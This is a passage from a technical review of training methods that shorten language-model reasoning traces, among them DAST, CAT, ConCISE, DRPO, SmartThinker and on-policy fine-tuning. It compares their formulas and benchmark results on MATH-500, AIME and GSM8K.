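A rule that always prefers the shortest correct trace pushes the model to shorten its reasoning equally on easy and hard problems. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAST*, found that this can greatly reduce a larger model's accuracy. They trained a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with SimPO on pairs of its shortest and longest correct traces. Answers on MATH-500 became 71% shorter, but accuracy fell from 94.4% to 89.0%. On AIME 2024, accuracy halved, from 73.3% to 36.7%. Several methods therefore shorten reasoning mostly on easy problems, which requires a measure of difficulty.

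### Difficulty for the model and for people

Most of these methods measure difficulty by the pass rate, the share of a model's sampled answers that are correct. The pass rate depends on both the model and the problem. Of the 1,389 LIMR problems that Hong and colleagues used, the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model solved 988 in all 16 attempts, while the 1.5-billion-parameter model did so for 488. Hong and colleagues describe these problems as objectively difficult but relatively easy for the model.

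The pass rate is also only an estimate. A model that solves a problem 90% of the time has a 19% chance of solving it in all 16 of 16 attempts, so a group of problems classed as easy will include some that the model occasionally fails.

Waheed, Mitra and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More Tokens*, used a human scale of difficulty instead. GPT-4o-mini rated each problem from 1 to 10, following a website's ratings of mathematics competitions, and then condensed long traces from stronger models using the rating as a guide. Supervised fine-tuning on the condensed traces cut the 7-billion-parameter model's answers on AIME 2025 from 6,360 tokens to 864, and accuracy fell from 35.0% to 8.4%. The trained model still wrote more on harder problems, but its AIME answers were only 3.5 times as long as its GSM8K answers, down from 11.5 times before training. DPO, with the original long traces as the rejected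 ones, then restored most of the accuracy (31.7%) and most of the length (5,724 tokens). Human ratings can rank problems by difficulty, but they don't show how many tokens a particular model needs for each one.

### Training only on problems the model has mastered

To test their rule of training only on problems that the model had solved 16 times out of 16, Hong and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-parameter model on the other groups, using their LCPO loss each time:

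| Training problems | Pass rate | Average length of preferred trace | MATH-500 accuracy | Tokens | GSM8K accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | – | 92.2% | 4,223 | 91.8% | 1,677 |
| Easy | 16 of 16 | 2,232 | 91.4% | 2,033 | 93.0% | 796 |
| Medium | 1 to 15 of 16 | 3,637 | 91.8% | 2,468 | 92.7% | 1,068 |
| Difficult | 0 of 16 | 3,681 | 92.0% | 3,130 | 92.5% | 1,364 |
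| All | Any | 3,270 | 91.8% | 2,954 | 92.3% | 1,180 |

Training on easy problems shortened the reasoning most. Hong and colleagues attribute this to the preferred traces, which are shorter and simpler on easy problems. Their limit of about 2,300 tokens on training traces may also have contributed, because the preferred traces for medium and difficult problems averaged more than 3,600 tokens. If the software cut traces at the limit, many of those pairs contained two traces of equal length, both missing their endings. The difficult group also had only 52 problems. With one pair per problem, the three passes they describe would give about 20 training steps, not 50.

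For difficult problems, accuracy barely changed even though every preferred trace was wrong. Hong and colleagues conclude that LCPO tolerates errors in the correctness labels. But the rejected traces were wrong too, so no pair favoured a wrong answer over a right one, and the model learned about length and almost nothing about correctness from them.

Training on the easy group shortened answers on MATH-500 by more than half at every difficulty level, so the filter didn't confine the shortening to easy problems. Answer length did rise with difficulty after training, whereas before training the model wrote more on the easiest level than on the next two.

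### A token budget from the pass rate

Shen and colleagues train on problems of all difficulties but give each one its own length budget. They sample 20 answers per problem, with a limit of 4,096 tokens, and compute

budget = p × (average length of the correct answers) + (1 − p) × 4,096

where p is the pass rate. If 15 of the 20 answers are correct and average 1,300 tokens, the budget is about 2,000 tokens. If all 20 are correct at that average, it is 1,300, and if none are, it is 4,096. Each answer then gets a score that depends on λ, its length minus the budget, divided by the budget:

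score of a correct answer = 0.5 − 0.5λ, but at least 0.1

score of a wrong answer = 0.9λ − 0.1, but at most −0.1

With a budget of 2,000 tokens, a correct answer scores 0.75 at 1,000 tokens and 0.25 at 3,000. A wrong answer scores −0.55 at 1,000 tokens and −0.1 at 2,000 or more. DAST builds pairs of correct answers, with the shorter preferred, and pairs of wrong answers, with the longer preferred. For each problem, it keeps the pair of each kind with the largest gap in score. It then discards the 15% to 18% of all pairs with the smallest gaps and trains with SimPO.

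The budget has less influence than one might expect. A shorter correct answer never scores below a longer one, whatever the budget, so DAST orders correct answers just as the uniform rule does. The budget changes only the size of the gaps, and so which pairs survive. Most of the adjustment to difficulty must come from the pairs of wrong answers, which exist only for problems that the model sometimes fails. Shen and colleagues' own tests on MATH-500, with the 7-billion-parameter model, support this:

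| Pairs used | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 93.2% | 4,039 |
| Two correct answers only | 90.0% | 1,625 |
| Two wrong answers only | 94.6% | 4,759 |
| Both (DAST) | 93.6% | 3,309 |

Pairs of wrong answers made up only 9% of the training data, about 900 pairs, but adding them doubled answer length and raised accuracy by 3.6 points. These pairs contain no correct solutions and only teach the model to keep working. Adding pairs with one correct and one wrong answer made little difference.

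DAST worked better on the 32-billion-parameter model that the uniform rule had damaged. The model's answers became 58.5% shorter on the easiest level of MATH-500 and 40.8% shorter on the hardest. On AIME 2024, its answers became 36% shorter, and it solved one more problem than before.

### Confidence as a measure of difficulty

Confidence is a finer measure than the pass rate because it can differ between answers to the same problem. Qiao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *ConCISE*, attribute much unnecessary checking to low confidence, and they build short traces by raising it. Whenever the model starts to re-examine a step, they insert a phrase that expresses certainty and have the model rewrite the step. Once the model has an answer, they append words such as "So I'm" and end the trace if the probabilities of continuations that express certainty add up to more than 0.5. They use the result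 as the preferred trace and the longest correct trace from eight samples as the rejected one.

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CAT*, measure confidence and leave it as it is. Their measure, self-certainty, compares the model's probabilities for the next token with an even spread over the whole vocabulary:

self-certainty = −(average of log(V × p) over all positions and all tokens in the vocabulary)

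Here V is the size of the vocabulary and p is the probability of a token. The score is zero when all tokens are equally likely and grows as the model rules tokens out. With a vocabulary of only four tokens, it works out as follows:

| Probabilities of the four tokens | Self-certainty |
|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 0 |
| 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% | 0.12 |
| 97%, 1%, 1%, 1% | 2.08 |
| 49.99%, 49.99%, 0.01%, 0.01% | 3.57 |

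In the last row, the model's probability is split between two tokens, yet it gets the highest score. The measure counts every token in the vocabulary equally, including the thousands that the model would never write, so a model split between "3" and "−3" can still score as very certain. On average, though, the measure works as intended. With Qwen3-8B, correct traces had higher self-certainty than wrong ones, length had little effect on the score, and the score fell from the easiest level of MATH to the hardest.

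CAT uses the same two kinds of pair as DAST, called conciseness pairs (two correct traces) and deliberation pairs (two wrong ones). Jiang and colleagues give separate formulas for how much each kind of pair is worth, but both reduce to

value = (1/short length − 1/long length) × (self-certainty of the short trace − self-certainty of the long trace)

A pair therefore has the highest value when the short trace is much shorter and has much higher self-certainty. For traces of 1,000 and 2,500 tokens with self-certainties of 18 and 16, the value is 0.0012. If the self-certainties were swapped, the value would be −0.0012 and CAT would probably drop the pair. Dropping it makes sense when both traces are correct, because a short answer with low confidence may have been a lucky guess. CAT keeps at most one pair of each kind per problem and discards the 15% with the lowest values. The 7-billion-parameter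 model produced 1,765 conciseness pairs and 130 deliberation pairs from 2,000 MATH problems. CAT still needs known answers to sort traces into correct and wrong, so it uses confidence in addition to the pass/fail check.

The loss is SimPO with an extra weight on each trace. The weight depends on ρ, the trace's self-certainty divided by the square root of its length. The shorter trace gets a weight of σ(ρ) and the longer one σ(1/ρ). For example, a 1,000-token trace and a 3,000-token trace that both have a self-certainty of 17 get weights of 0.63 and 0.96.

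Jiang and colleagues set β to 200. If both traces average −0.25 per token, the formula as printed gives weighted scores of −31.6 for the short trace and −48.1 for the long one. With γ (1) subtracted, a conciseness pair starts with a margin of about 15.5, so it has almost no effect on training. A deliberation pair starts at about −17.5 and has full effect. Yet the trained model did write less, so either the code differs from the formula or most of the shortening came from pairs whose short trace was much less predictable than the long one.

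Jiang and colleagues compared CAT with three other methods, all trained with SimPO. These are the averages of three runs with the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model:

| Method | MATH-500 | Tokens | AIME 2024 | Tokens | GPQA | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 91.7% | 3,657 | 53.3% | 12,831 | 49.2% | 8,553 |
| Trimmed shortest trace (Chen and colleagues) | 89.6% | 2,421 | 52.2% | 10,030 | 49.8% | 7,270 |
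| ConCISE | 89.5% | 2,187 | 48.9% | 8,854 | 50.2% | 6,030 |
| DAST | 93.5% | 2,997 | 56.7% | 10,804 | 52.0% | 8,068 |
| CAT | 93.9% | 2,431 | 58.9% | 9,880 | 54.0% | 7,781 |

CAT had the highest accuracy on all three tests, and its answers were shorter than DAST's. On AIME, it led DAST by two answers out of 90 and the original model by five, so neither lead is reliable. Its advantage in length on MATH-500 is more convincing. Without self-certainty in either the pairs or the loss, CAT scored 92.6% on MATH-500 with 2,511 tokens, but its accuracy on AIME fell to 50.0%. Most of the shortening on MATH-500 therefore doesn't depend on self-certainty, which may instead help preserve accuracy on harder problems.

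ConCISE produced the fewest tokens and lost the most accuracy on AIME. Qiao and colleagues had found a similar drop in their own tests, from 54.2% to 48.3% over eight answers per problem. They also tested the two parts of the method separately, with supervised fine-tuning. Ending traces early cut tokens by 10% without changing accuracy on AIME, while the inserted phrases cut tokens by 25% but lowered accuracy to 51.3%. Removing the checks after an answer therefore seems safer than removing the doubts before it.

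### Conflicting measurements of DAST

Three groups have tested DAST on the 7-billion-parameter model, with different results:

| | Shen and colleagues | Jiang and colleagues | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in length, MATH-500 | −18.1% | −18.0% | −15.6% |
| Change in length, AIME 2024 | +1.9% | −15.8% | +15.1% |
| Change in length, GPQA | −4.2% | −5.7% | +17.1% |
| Accuracy, AIME 2024 | 60.0% to 70.0% | 53.3% to 56.7% | 51.5% to 50.8% |
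| Choice of tokens | Always the most likely | Sampled, 3 runs | Sampled, 16 runs on AIME |

They agree only on MATH-500, which resembles DAST's training problems. Hong and colleagues also measured increases of 37% on Minerva-Math, 18% on OlympiadBench and 33% on MMLU.

The groups probably didn't test the same trained model. Hong and colleagues used the model that Shen and colleagues released, which was trained on 10,295 pairs. Jiang and colleagues must have trained at least some versions themselves, because they report DAST results for two models that Shen and colleagues didn't use. They trained each method on about as much data as CAT, which used fewer than 2,000 pairs. Training on more pairs that reward long wrong answers could have made the released model wordier on tests where it often fails.

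How a model picks each token also affects the average length of its answers. A model that always picks the most likely token can get stuck repeating itself until it reaches the limit of 32,768 tokens. One such answer raises the average over the 30 AIME problems by about 750 tokens, or 7%.

There may also be an error in the AIME comparison. Shen and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues both report an average length of 10,804 tokens for DAST on AIME, although they generated answers differently. Such an exact match is unlikely to be a coincidence. If Jiang and colleagues copied the number from the earlier results, their 15.8% reduction compares lengths from two different set-ups.

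DAST is designed to make models write more on hard tests, but the extra tokens should produce more correct answers. In Hong and colleagues' tests, accuracy fell slightly on all three mathematics sets where the answers got longer. It also fell by 1.8 points on WinoGrande, a test of common sense that most people find easy, where answers grew by 56%. The original model scored only 61% on WinoGrande, so many of the questions are hard as measured by its pass rate, but a low pass rate does not show that longer reasoning would help.

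### Deciding whether to reason at all

Some methods teach a model to choose between a long reasoning trace and a short one, or none. *Ada-R1* (2025) uses DPO to teach this to a 7-billion-parameter model. The model chose long reasoning least often on the easiest level of MATH and most often on the hardest. It was about as accurate as DeepSeek's model, which always reasons at length, and more accurate than a model that always reasons briefly, especially on the three hardest levels.

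Jang, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Reason for Text-to-SQL via SFT and DPO*, applied the idea to turning questions into database queries, using a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 coding model. The model answered each training question 16 times with reasoning and 16 times without. If all 16 direct answers were right, the training example contained no reasoning. Otherwise, it contained a correct reasoning trace, if there was one. A round of DPO then trained the model to prefer direct answers on questions where these were always right, and on other questions to prefer, in general, whichever mode succeeded more often.

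On Spider, one of the two tests, the model that chooses whether to reason used 176 tokens per question and got 86.2% right. A version fine-tuned to reason every time used 236 tokens and got 84.6%. A version that never reasoned got 84.2% with only 33 tokens, so reasoning added little on this test, and choosing the wrong mode would have lost little accuracy. The reasoning traces are also far shorter than those in competition mathematics.

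Long and short answers often come from different models, which complicates training. Lin, Zou and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Learning When to Think*, using models that answer questions about images. A reference model that normally answers directly gives long traces a very low probability, and one that normally reasons gives direct answers a very low probability. Using either one as the reference can therefore push the trained model towards always answering directly or always reasoning. They used a mixture of the two instead and weighted each answer by its correctness and brevity. The trained model reasoned at length on 24.1% of questions across their tests.

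### Abandoning good ideas too early

Models can also give up on a promising idea before working it out, which researchers call underthinking. The term refers to how far a model pursues each idea, so even a very long trace can show it. *SteadyThought* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) builds preference pairs at the points where a trace changes direction. It detects these points from words like "alternatively", or from high uncertainty on both sides of a paragraph break.

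To test whether an abandoned idea was promising, the researchers give the model only the question and that idea and have it continue. They make words such as "wait" and "but" almost impossible to generate, so the model can't easily change course. If it reaches the right answer, they use this continuation as the preferred trace and the part of the original trace after the change of direction as the rejected one. They then train the model on this pair with SimPO. A single success may be luck, but the comparison starts exactly where the model abandoned the idea, and the loss excludes the reasoning before that point.

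Accuracy rose and length fell on both mathematics tests for Qwen3-8B:

| Training of Qwen3-8B | MATH-500 | Tokens | AIME 2024 | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 91.4% | 4,724 | 62.1% | 10,895 |
| SimPO on whole traces | 93.6% | 2,908 | 60.8% | 9,151 |
| DPO from the change of direction | 92.8% | 4,594 | 60.0% | 10,628 |
| SteadyThought | 93.4% | 2,139 | 64.6% | 7,640 |

Pursuing one idea to the end takes fewer tokens than starting several, so it reduces both underthinking and overthinking. DPO barely shortened the answers here, although Hong and colleagues had found it more effective than SimPO. This again suggests that how such methods rank depends on the preference pairs and settings.

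### When the model is confident and wrong

The hardest case for all these methods is a problem that a model gets wrong with full confidence. Suppose it gives the same wrong answer in all 20 samples, always briefly and with high self-certainty. Hong and colleagues' filter excludes the problem. DAST gives it the maximum budget and prefers the longest wrong answer, while CAT's deliberation pairs are meant to penalise short, confident mistakes.

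However, DAST and CAT both rank pairs by how much the two traces differ. If the wrong answers have between 900 and 1,000 tokens and self-certainties between 17.8 and 18, the highest-scoring pair gets about 0.00002 under CAT. A pair of wrong answers with 800 and 3,000 tokens and self-certainties of 18 and 15 scores over 100 times as much. CAT would probably discard the first pair, so the model's most consistent mistakes are the least likely to influence its training.

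Another difficulty is that developers know the right answers during training, but on a new problem the model has only its own sense of how hard the problem is, and it can't easily tell a confident mistake from a problem it has mastered. In CAT's data for the 7-billion-parameter model, 93% of the pairs favor the shorter trace. Qiao and colleagues built ConCISE's traces only from questions that the model had answered correctly, so their data contain few cases in which doubt would have prevented a wrong answer. Jang and colleagues warn that their model may skip reasoning on queries that it wrongly treats as simple, which also leaves no trace for a person to check for the mistake.

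Peng and colleagues ran the closest experimental test. They collected problems on which the original model's first idea was wrong, according to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and had the models continue from that idea. The trained models recovered more often than the originals, even though training to persist with good ideas could have made them persist with bad ones too. The 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's accuracy rose from 13.2% to 20.3% and Qwen3-8B's from 23.5% to 26.6%, while both used about 30% fewer tokens. But a model isn't always confident in a wrong first idea, and both models still failed on more than 70% of attempts.

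## Length penalties in reinforcement learning

Preference pairs stay fixed during training, while reinforcement learning scores answers that the model has just written. If the model starts to produce correct reasoning less often, its rewards fall, and later updates can reverse the change. This protection is incomplete because training with a reward that also favours brevity can make long correct answers less likely. Even a reward for correctness alone can have this effect indirectly.

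### How a correct answer gets a negative score

GRPO samples a group of answers to each problem and scores every answer against the group:

score = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards in the group

An answer with a positive score becomes more likely, token by token, and an answer with a negative score becomes less likely. To shorten reasoning, developers usually reduce the reward for a correct answer as it gets longer. Suppose a model writes four answers to a problem:

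| Answer | Reward without length penalty | Score | Reward with length penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, short | 1 | +0.58 | 1.0 | +1.00 |
| Correct, slightly longer | 1 | +0.58 | 0.95 | +0.88 |
| Correct, long | 1 | +0.58 | 0.4 | −0.45 |
| Wrong | 0 | −1.73 | 0 | −1.42 |

With the penalty, the average reward is 0.59. The long correct answer earns only 0.4, so training now makes both it and the wrong answer less likely.

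In *DRPO*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) consider this the root cause of models losing accuracy when reinforcement learning shortens their reasoning. They applied six published length rewards to a made-up group of eight correct and two wrong answers. Every reward gave at least one correct answer a negative score, and one gave negative scores to six of the eight.

However, this takes a strong penalty unless nearly all the answers are correct. In their main illustration, three correct answers of 2,000, 2,500 and 4,000 tokens earn 0.73, 0.60 and 0.20, and three wrong ones earn nothing. The average is 0.26, so the longest correct answer scores below zero. These rewards come from a formula by Daman Arora and Andrea Zanette, whose method is known as TrEff:

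reward of a correct answer = 1 − α × σ(z)

z is the number of standard deviations by which the answer's length exceeds the average length of the correct answers. The illustration sets α to 1, but the highest value in the experiments was 0.4. With α at 0.4, the longest answer would earn 0.68, well above the group's average of 0.40.

But when every answer in the group is correct, even a weak length penalty pushes some of them below the average. Dividing by the standard deviation then removes the difference between weak and strong penalties. Rewards of 1, 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97 produce the same scores as 1, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, from +1.34 down to −1.34. GRPO therefore applies even a tiny length penalty at full strength to problems that the model always solves.

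A negative score for a correct answer isn't necessarily harmful. Each of Hong and colleagues' preference pairs trains the model against a long correct trace, yet their models lost little accuracy. They used only problems that the model had solved every time, so it also had shorter correct traces to learn from. On a problem that the model rarely solves, the long trace may be the only correct one it produces.

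### Likelihood displacement without a length penalty

Correct answers can lose likelihood under GRPO even when their scores are positive. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, tested this on three models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, with a reward for correctness only. For each mathematics problem, they sampled eight answers, made a single GRPO update, measured the change in the log-likelihood of the correct answers and reset the model. On many problems the correct answers barely gained likelihood, and for DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter model a significant share of them lost it.

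The cause, as under DPO, is that wrong answers contain a lot of correct reasoning, and training makes that reasoning less likely along with the mistakes. The smallest gains came on problems where a wrong answer was nearly right, or had the right result in the wrong format. GRPO's scoring probably makes this worse. If seven of eight answers are correct, each correct one scores +0.38 and the wrong one scores −2.65. Training therefore penalizes wrong answers most heavily on problems the model nearly always solves, and these answers are likely to resemble its correct ones.

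Deng and colleagues removed the penalty on wrong answers by training only on answers with positive scores. The correct answers gained much more likelihood, but the model's average performance was 1.3% lower than with ordinary GRPO. They got better results by reducing the penalty only on the tokens in wrong answers that did most to lower the likelihood of the correct ones. This improved results for models of up to 3 billion parameters.

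Displacement can build up over longer training. In *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer factual questions using a search engine. Between about steps 60 and 120, correct answers became steadily less likely while the reward was still rising. The decline then accelerated and training collapsed. By step 140, around 60% of wrong answers began with a correct search, which training penalised along with the rest of the answer. A penalty on falls in likelihood, applied only to the tokens responsible, prevented the collapse. The search results also contributed to the collapse, because the model hadn't written them and was less certain of what should follow. Mathematics without tools may therefore be less prone to collapse, but even there a rising reward doesn't prove that correct reasoning is becoming more likely.

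### Comparing correct answers only with each other

DRPO removes negative scores for correct answers altogether. It builds on DisCO, an earlier method that raises the average log-likelihood of correct answers and lowers that of wrong ones, with a limit on how far the model can move in each step. DRPO keeps the treatment of wrong answers and changes only how much each correct answer counts:

weight of a correct answer ∝ exp( (1 − length / C) / λ )

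C is the maximum length, and λ sets how strongly the method favours short answers. The weights depend only on the other correct answers to the same problem. With C at 8,000, the three correct answers from the illustration share the upward push as follows:

| Length | No length reward | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens | 33% | 40% | 62% |
| 2,500 tokens | 33% | 36% | 33% |
| 4,000 tokens | 33% | 24% | 5% |

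The formula is the same reweighting that underlies DPO, with brevity as the reward and the model's current correct answers as the starting point. A weight can approach zero but never become negative. A long correct answer can still lose probability, because shorter ones gain and the total is fixed, and because training against wrong answers can lower it indirectly.

Li and colleagues trained three DeepSeek models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and compared each with a version trained the same way but without the length reward. On GSM8K, the smallest model's answers shrank by 77%, from 1,563 to 356 tokens, and its accuracy fell by 1.1% in relative terms. The 7-billion-parameter model's answers shrank by 73% and its accuracy fell by 0.6%. Averaged over four sets of mathematics problems, the 7-billion-parameter model used 51% fewer tokens and lost 2.6% of its accuracy. TrEff's reward reduced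 tokens by 38% and accuracy by 7.1%.

Accuracy fell more on hard problems. For AIME 2024 and 2025 together, the paper reports a score equal to the relative cut in length minus ten times the relative loss of accuracy. The smallest model scored −0.73 at the setting that gave the 77% cut on GSM8K, so it must have lost at least 7% of its accuracy on AIME. The test also stopped every answer at 8,000 tokens, which favours models that write less. Strong compression can therefore reduce accuracy even when training avoids negative scores.

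### Diluted baselines and mismatched penalties

Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, trace the loss of accuracy to two other faults. If a correct answer earns 1 − γ × length and a wrong one earns nothing, then before division by the standard deviation a correct answer's score is

(1 − p) − γ × (length − p × average length of correct answers)

where p is the share of answers that are correct. The formula should compare the answer with the average correct length, but it uses only a fraction p of that. If two of eight answers are correct and average 4,000 tokens, the comparison length is 1,000 tokens. Peng and colleagues call this dilution of the baseline.

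Dilution mainly weakens the reward for correct answers. It lowers the scores of all correct answers to a problem by the same amount, so it doesn't change which of them training favours. It rarely makes a score negative on hard problems, because the first term is large for those problems. With γ at 0.0001, a 5,000-token answer in this example scores 0.35, compared with 0.65 without dilution.

The second fault is applying the same penalty strength to every problem. Peng and colleagues argue that this is too harsh on hard problems and too lenient on easy ones, but their own test of a fixed penalty supports only part of that argument. On GSM8K, the easiest set, the penalty cut the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's answers from 1,683 to 421 tokens, and accuracy fell from 81.2% to 76.1%. On AIME 2025, accuracy rose from 21.9% to 23.3%, though it reached 25.0% without a penalty. The fixed penalty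 was too harsh on the easy problems, as one would expect if GRPO magnifies small differences among correct answers.

The DDCA method gives each answer separate scores for correctness and length. The length score compares a correct answer only with other correct ones, compresses the result into a limited range and multiplies it by the problem's pass rate, p. Length therefore has little effect when only one of eight answers is correct. When all eight are correct, the scores depend only on length, and the longer answers get negative scores.

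After training with DDCA, the same model scored 85.0% on GSM8K with 1,211 tokens and 26.5% on AIME 2025 with 9,616 tokens, down from 12,158. The paper highlights a 60% reduction in length on easy problems, but that result comes from a different starting model, DeepScaleR, which lost 1.3 points on AIME 2025. When the first model was trained without scaling by pass rate, it scored 21.9% on AIME 2025 instead of 26.5%, a difference of one or two problems. When the two scores were not separated, its answers on MATH-500 were 22% longer and about as accurate. The diluted baseline thus made training shorten answers less, although the derivation suggests that it would penalize length too much.

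### A length target for each problem

SmartThinker, the method of Hu and colleagues, penalises a correct answer only if it exceeds an estimate of the best length for that problem. Under their bell-curve model of answer lengths, the estimate is

target = (s² × m⁺ − s⁺² × m) / (s² − s⁺²)

Here m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the lengths of all answers, and m⁺ and s⁺ are the same statistics for the correct answers. If all answers average 4,000 tokens with a standard deviation of 1,500, and the correct ones average 3,500 with a standard deviation of 1,000, the target is 3,100 tokens. When correct answers tend to be longer than the rest, the target rises and the penalty may disappear. With only eight answers per group, the estimate must be very noisy.

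The method then gives each group the strongest penalty that leaves no correct answer with a negative score. Suppose three of a group's four answers are correct, with 2,000, 3,000 and 5,000 tokens, and the target is 3,000. The longest correct answer's reward drops to 0.67, the group's average, so its score is zero.

If every answer in a group is correct, the only strength that satisfies this rule is zero, so the group has no effect on training. SmartThinker therefore trains the model to be brief only on problems that it sometimes fails, whereas Hong and colleagues used only problems that the model never failed. Both approaches shortened reasoning substantially, so neither kind of problem is essential.

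After 75 training steps, the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model used 36% fewer tokens across MATH-500, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023, and average accuracy rose from 73.1% to 74.5%. Most of the gain came from AIME 2025, where the model solved about two more problems. In a test with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, a fixed penalty strength lowered average accuracy from 61.9% to 57.5%. It also cut the average length from 5,169 to 3,644 tokens, so the extra shortening may explain the lower accuracy just as well as negative scores do.

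### Cutting off only the outliers

In *Anti-Length Shift*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) observe that under ordinary GRPO, answers got longer even on problems where every answer in the group was correct. Such a group contributes nothing to training, because its rewards are identical and all its scores are therefore zero. Words such as "wait" and "however" also became more common on easy and hard problems alike. Wu and colleagues conclude that habits that help on hard problems spread to easy ones because the model uses the same parameters for both.

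The proposed remedy, Dynamic Outlier Truncation (DOT), acts only on groups in which all answers are correct. It cuts off any answer that exceeds the group's average length by more than three standard deviations. If 32 answers average 2,000 tokens with a standard deviation of 500, the cutoff is 3,500 tokens. A 4,000-token answer loses its ending, including the final result, so its reward drops to zero. Its score becomes −5.6, and every other answer's score becomes +0.18. The method needs large groups because no answer in a group of eight can be three standard deviations longer than the average.

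DOT gives some correct answers a negative score, which DRPO and SmartThinker are designed to avoid. The negative score affected fewer than 0.5% of answers, and accuracy didn't fall. When Wu and colleagues also applied the cutoff to groups containing wrong answers, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME 2024 dropped from 52.2% to 47.8%, at nearly the same length. Cutoffs of one or two standard deviations made training collapse. These results suggest that penalizing a long correct answer is safe when the model reliably solves the problem and the answer is far longer than necessary.

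The full recipe raised this model's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 30.0% to 52.2% and cut its token use from 15,498 to 5,151. DOT accounts for only a small part of either change. The same training without DOT reached 51.5% with 6,879 tokens, which is more than 80% of the reduction in tokens. One likely cause of that reduction is the limit of 8,000 tokens per answer during training. An answer that reaches the limit normally has no final result and receives no reward, which in effect penalizes length on every problem, including hard ones.

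### Fine-tuning on fresh short answers

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning*, question whether efficient reasoning needs elaborate rewards at all. Their method also has no preference loss and no rejected traces. It repeats four steps:

1. The current model writes several answers to each problem.
2. A program discards every answer that is wrong or longer than 3,500 tokens.
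3. An ordinary supervised fine-tuning update raises the likelihood of the answers that remain.
4. The updated model writes the next set of answers.

Zhao and colleagues derived this procedure by simplifying GRPO. They removed the penalty for moving away from the reference model because it guards against an imperfect reward model, and here a program can check correctness and length instead. They also removed the division by the standard deviation, which exaggerates small differences, and the subtraction of the group's average. With a reward of 1 for a short correct answer and 0 for anything else, the remaining update is the same as in supervised fine-tuning.

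There is a simple reason why it works. When the model samples its own answers, the average update points in the direction that most increases the total probability of short correct answers:

gradient of P(short and correct) = average over sampled answers of [1 if short and correct, otherwise 0] × gradient of log p(answer)

Preference losses can't compute this total and rely on one pair of traces instead. The equation holds only if the answers come from the current model at a temperature of 1 and long and short answers get the same weight per token. In practice, lower temperatures shortened answers too far and damaged accuracy, and higher ones made training unstable. Dividing each answer's log-likelihood by its own length caused a collapse after about 250 steps, so Zhao and colleagues divide by the longest length in the batch.

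Averaged over five sets of mathematics problems, the results were:

| Model | Method | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | None | 59.0% | 10,178 |
| | ThinkPrune | 56.8% | 2,806 |
| | On-policy fine-tuning | 59.9% | 2,186 |
| 7 billion parameters | None | 73.3% | 8,199 |
| | ThinkPrune | 69.7% | 4,188 |
| | On-policy fine-tuning | 72.8% | 2,454 |

The smaller model's answers became 79% shorter with no loss of accuracy. ThinkPrune also rewards only correct answers within a length limit, but it uses GRPO, which gives a correct answer over the limit the same negative score as a wrong one. On-policy fine-tuning leaves such answers out of training. It was more accurate than ThinkPrune at both model sizes, produced shorter answers, and needed about 30% of the training time. The share of problems that its models solved at least once in many attempts didn't fall, so they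 hadn't settled on a single approach to each problem.

To test how much fresh answers matter, Zhao and colleagues sampled larger batches from the model and trained on each batch before sampling again, seven times in all. Each batch covered as many problems as 50 steps of the normal method. Answers got only a little shorter, and accuracy fell substantially. This challenges training on fixed preference pairs, but only indirectly, because the variant had no rejected traces. Hong and colleagues also got little shortening on MATH-500 from supervised fine-tuning on fixed traces, but much more from DPO and LCPO on the same data.

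Zhao and colleagues' results pose a narrower challenge to reinforcement learning. As they note, the simplified update matches REINFORCE, a reinforcement-learning algorithm from 1992, and the filter is the crudest form of length penalty. Their results are evidence against complicated scoring and for training on the model's own latest answers. The results also apply to models that can already reason. Deng and colleagues found wrong answers useful for making a model more accurate, while here the model only has to choose among solutions it can already write.

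### Offline pairs and online methods compared

Hong and colleagues tested their own offline method, LCPO, against two online ones. L1 trains a model to keep to a length stated in the prompt, either exactly (L1-Exact) or as a maximum (L1-Max). TrEff uses the reward described above. The table shows their results for the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on AIME 2024, followed by those of two later groups. Each group measured the original model itself:

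| Tested by | Method | Accuracy | Tokens | Change in length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | None | 51.5% | 13,411 | – |
| | L1-Exact | 21.0% | 3,442 | −74% |
| | L1-Max | 25.0% | 3,560 | −73% |
| | TrEff | 48.1% | 10,204 | −24% |
| | LCPO | 48.8% | 6,892 | −49% |
| Zhao and colleagues | None | 54.0% | 13,960 | – |
| | L1 | 39.3% | 3,390 | −76% |
| | TrEff | 53.3% | 9,858 | −29% |
| | On-policy fine-tuning | 52.6% | 4,594 | −67% |
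| Wu and colleagues | None | 55.1% | 13,088 | – |
| | Reinforcement learning without DOT | 57.6% | 9,983 | −24% |
| | DOT, limit of 4,000 tokens | 54.8% | 2,958 | −77% |
| | DOT, limit of 8,000 tokens | 62.6% | 4,903 | −63% |

In Hong and colleagues' tests, LCPO was about as accurate as TrEff and used a third fewer tokens. L1 used the fewest tokens but lost more than half of the original model's accuracy. L1-Exact used about as many tokens on GSM8K (3,320) as on AIME, while the original model averaged half as many on GSM8K and four times as many on AIME, so a fixed length suits neither benchmark.

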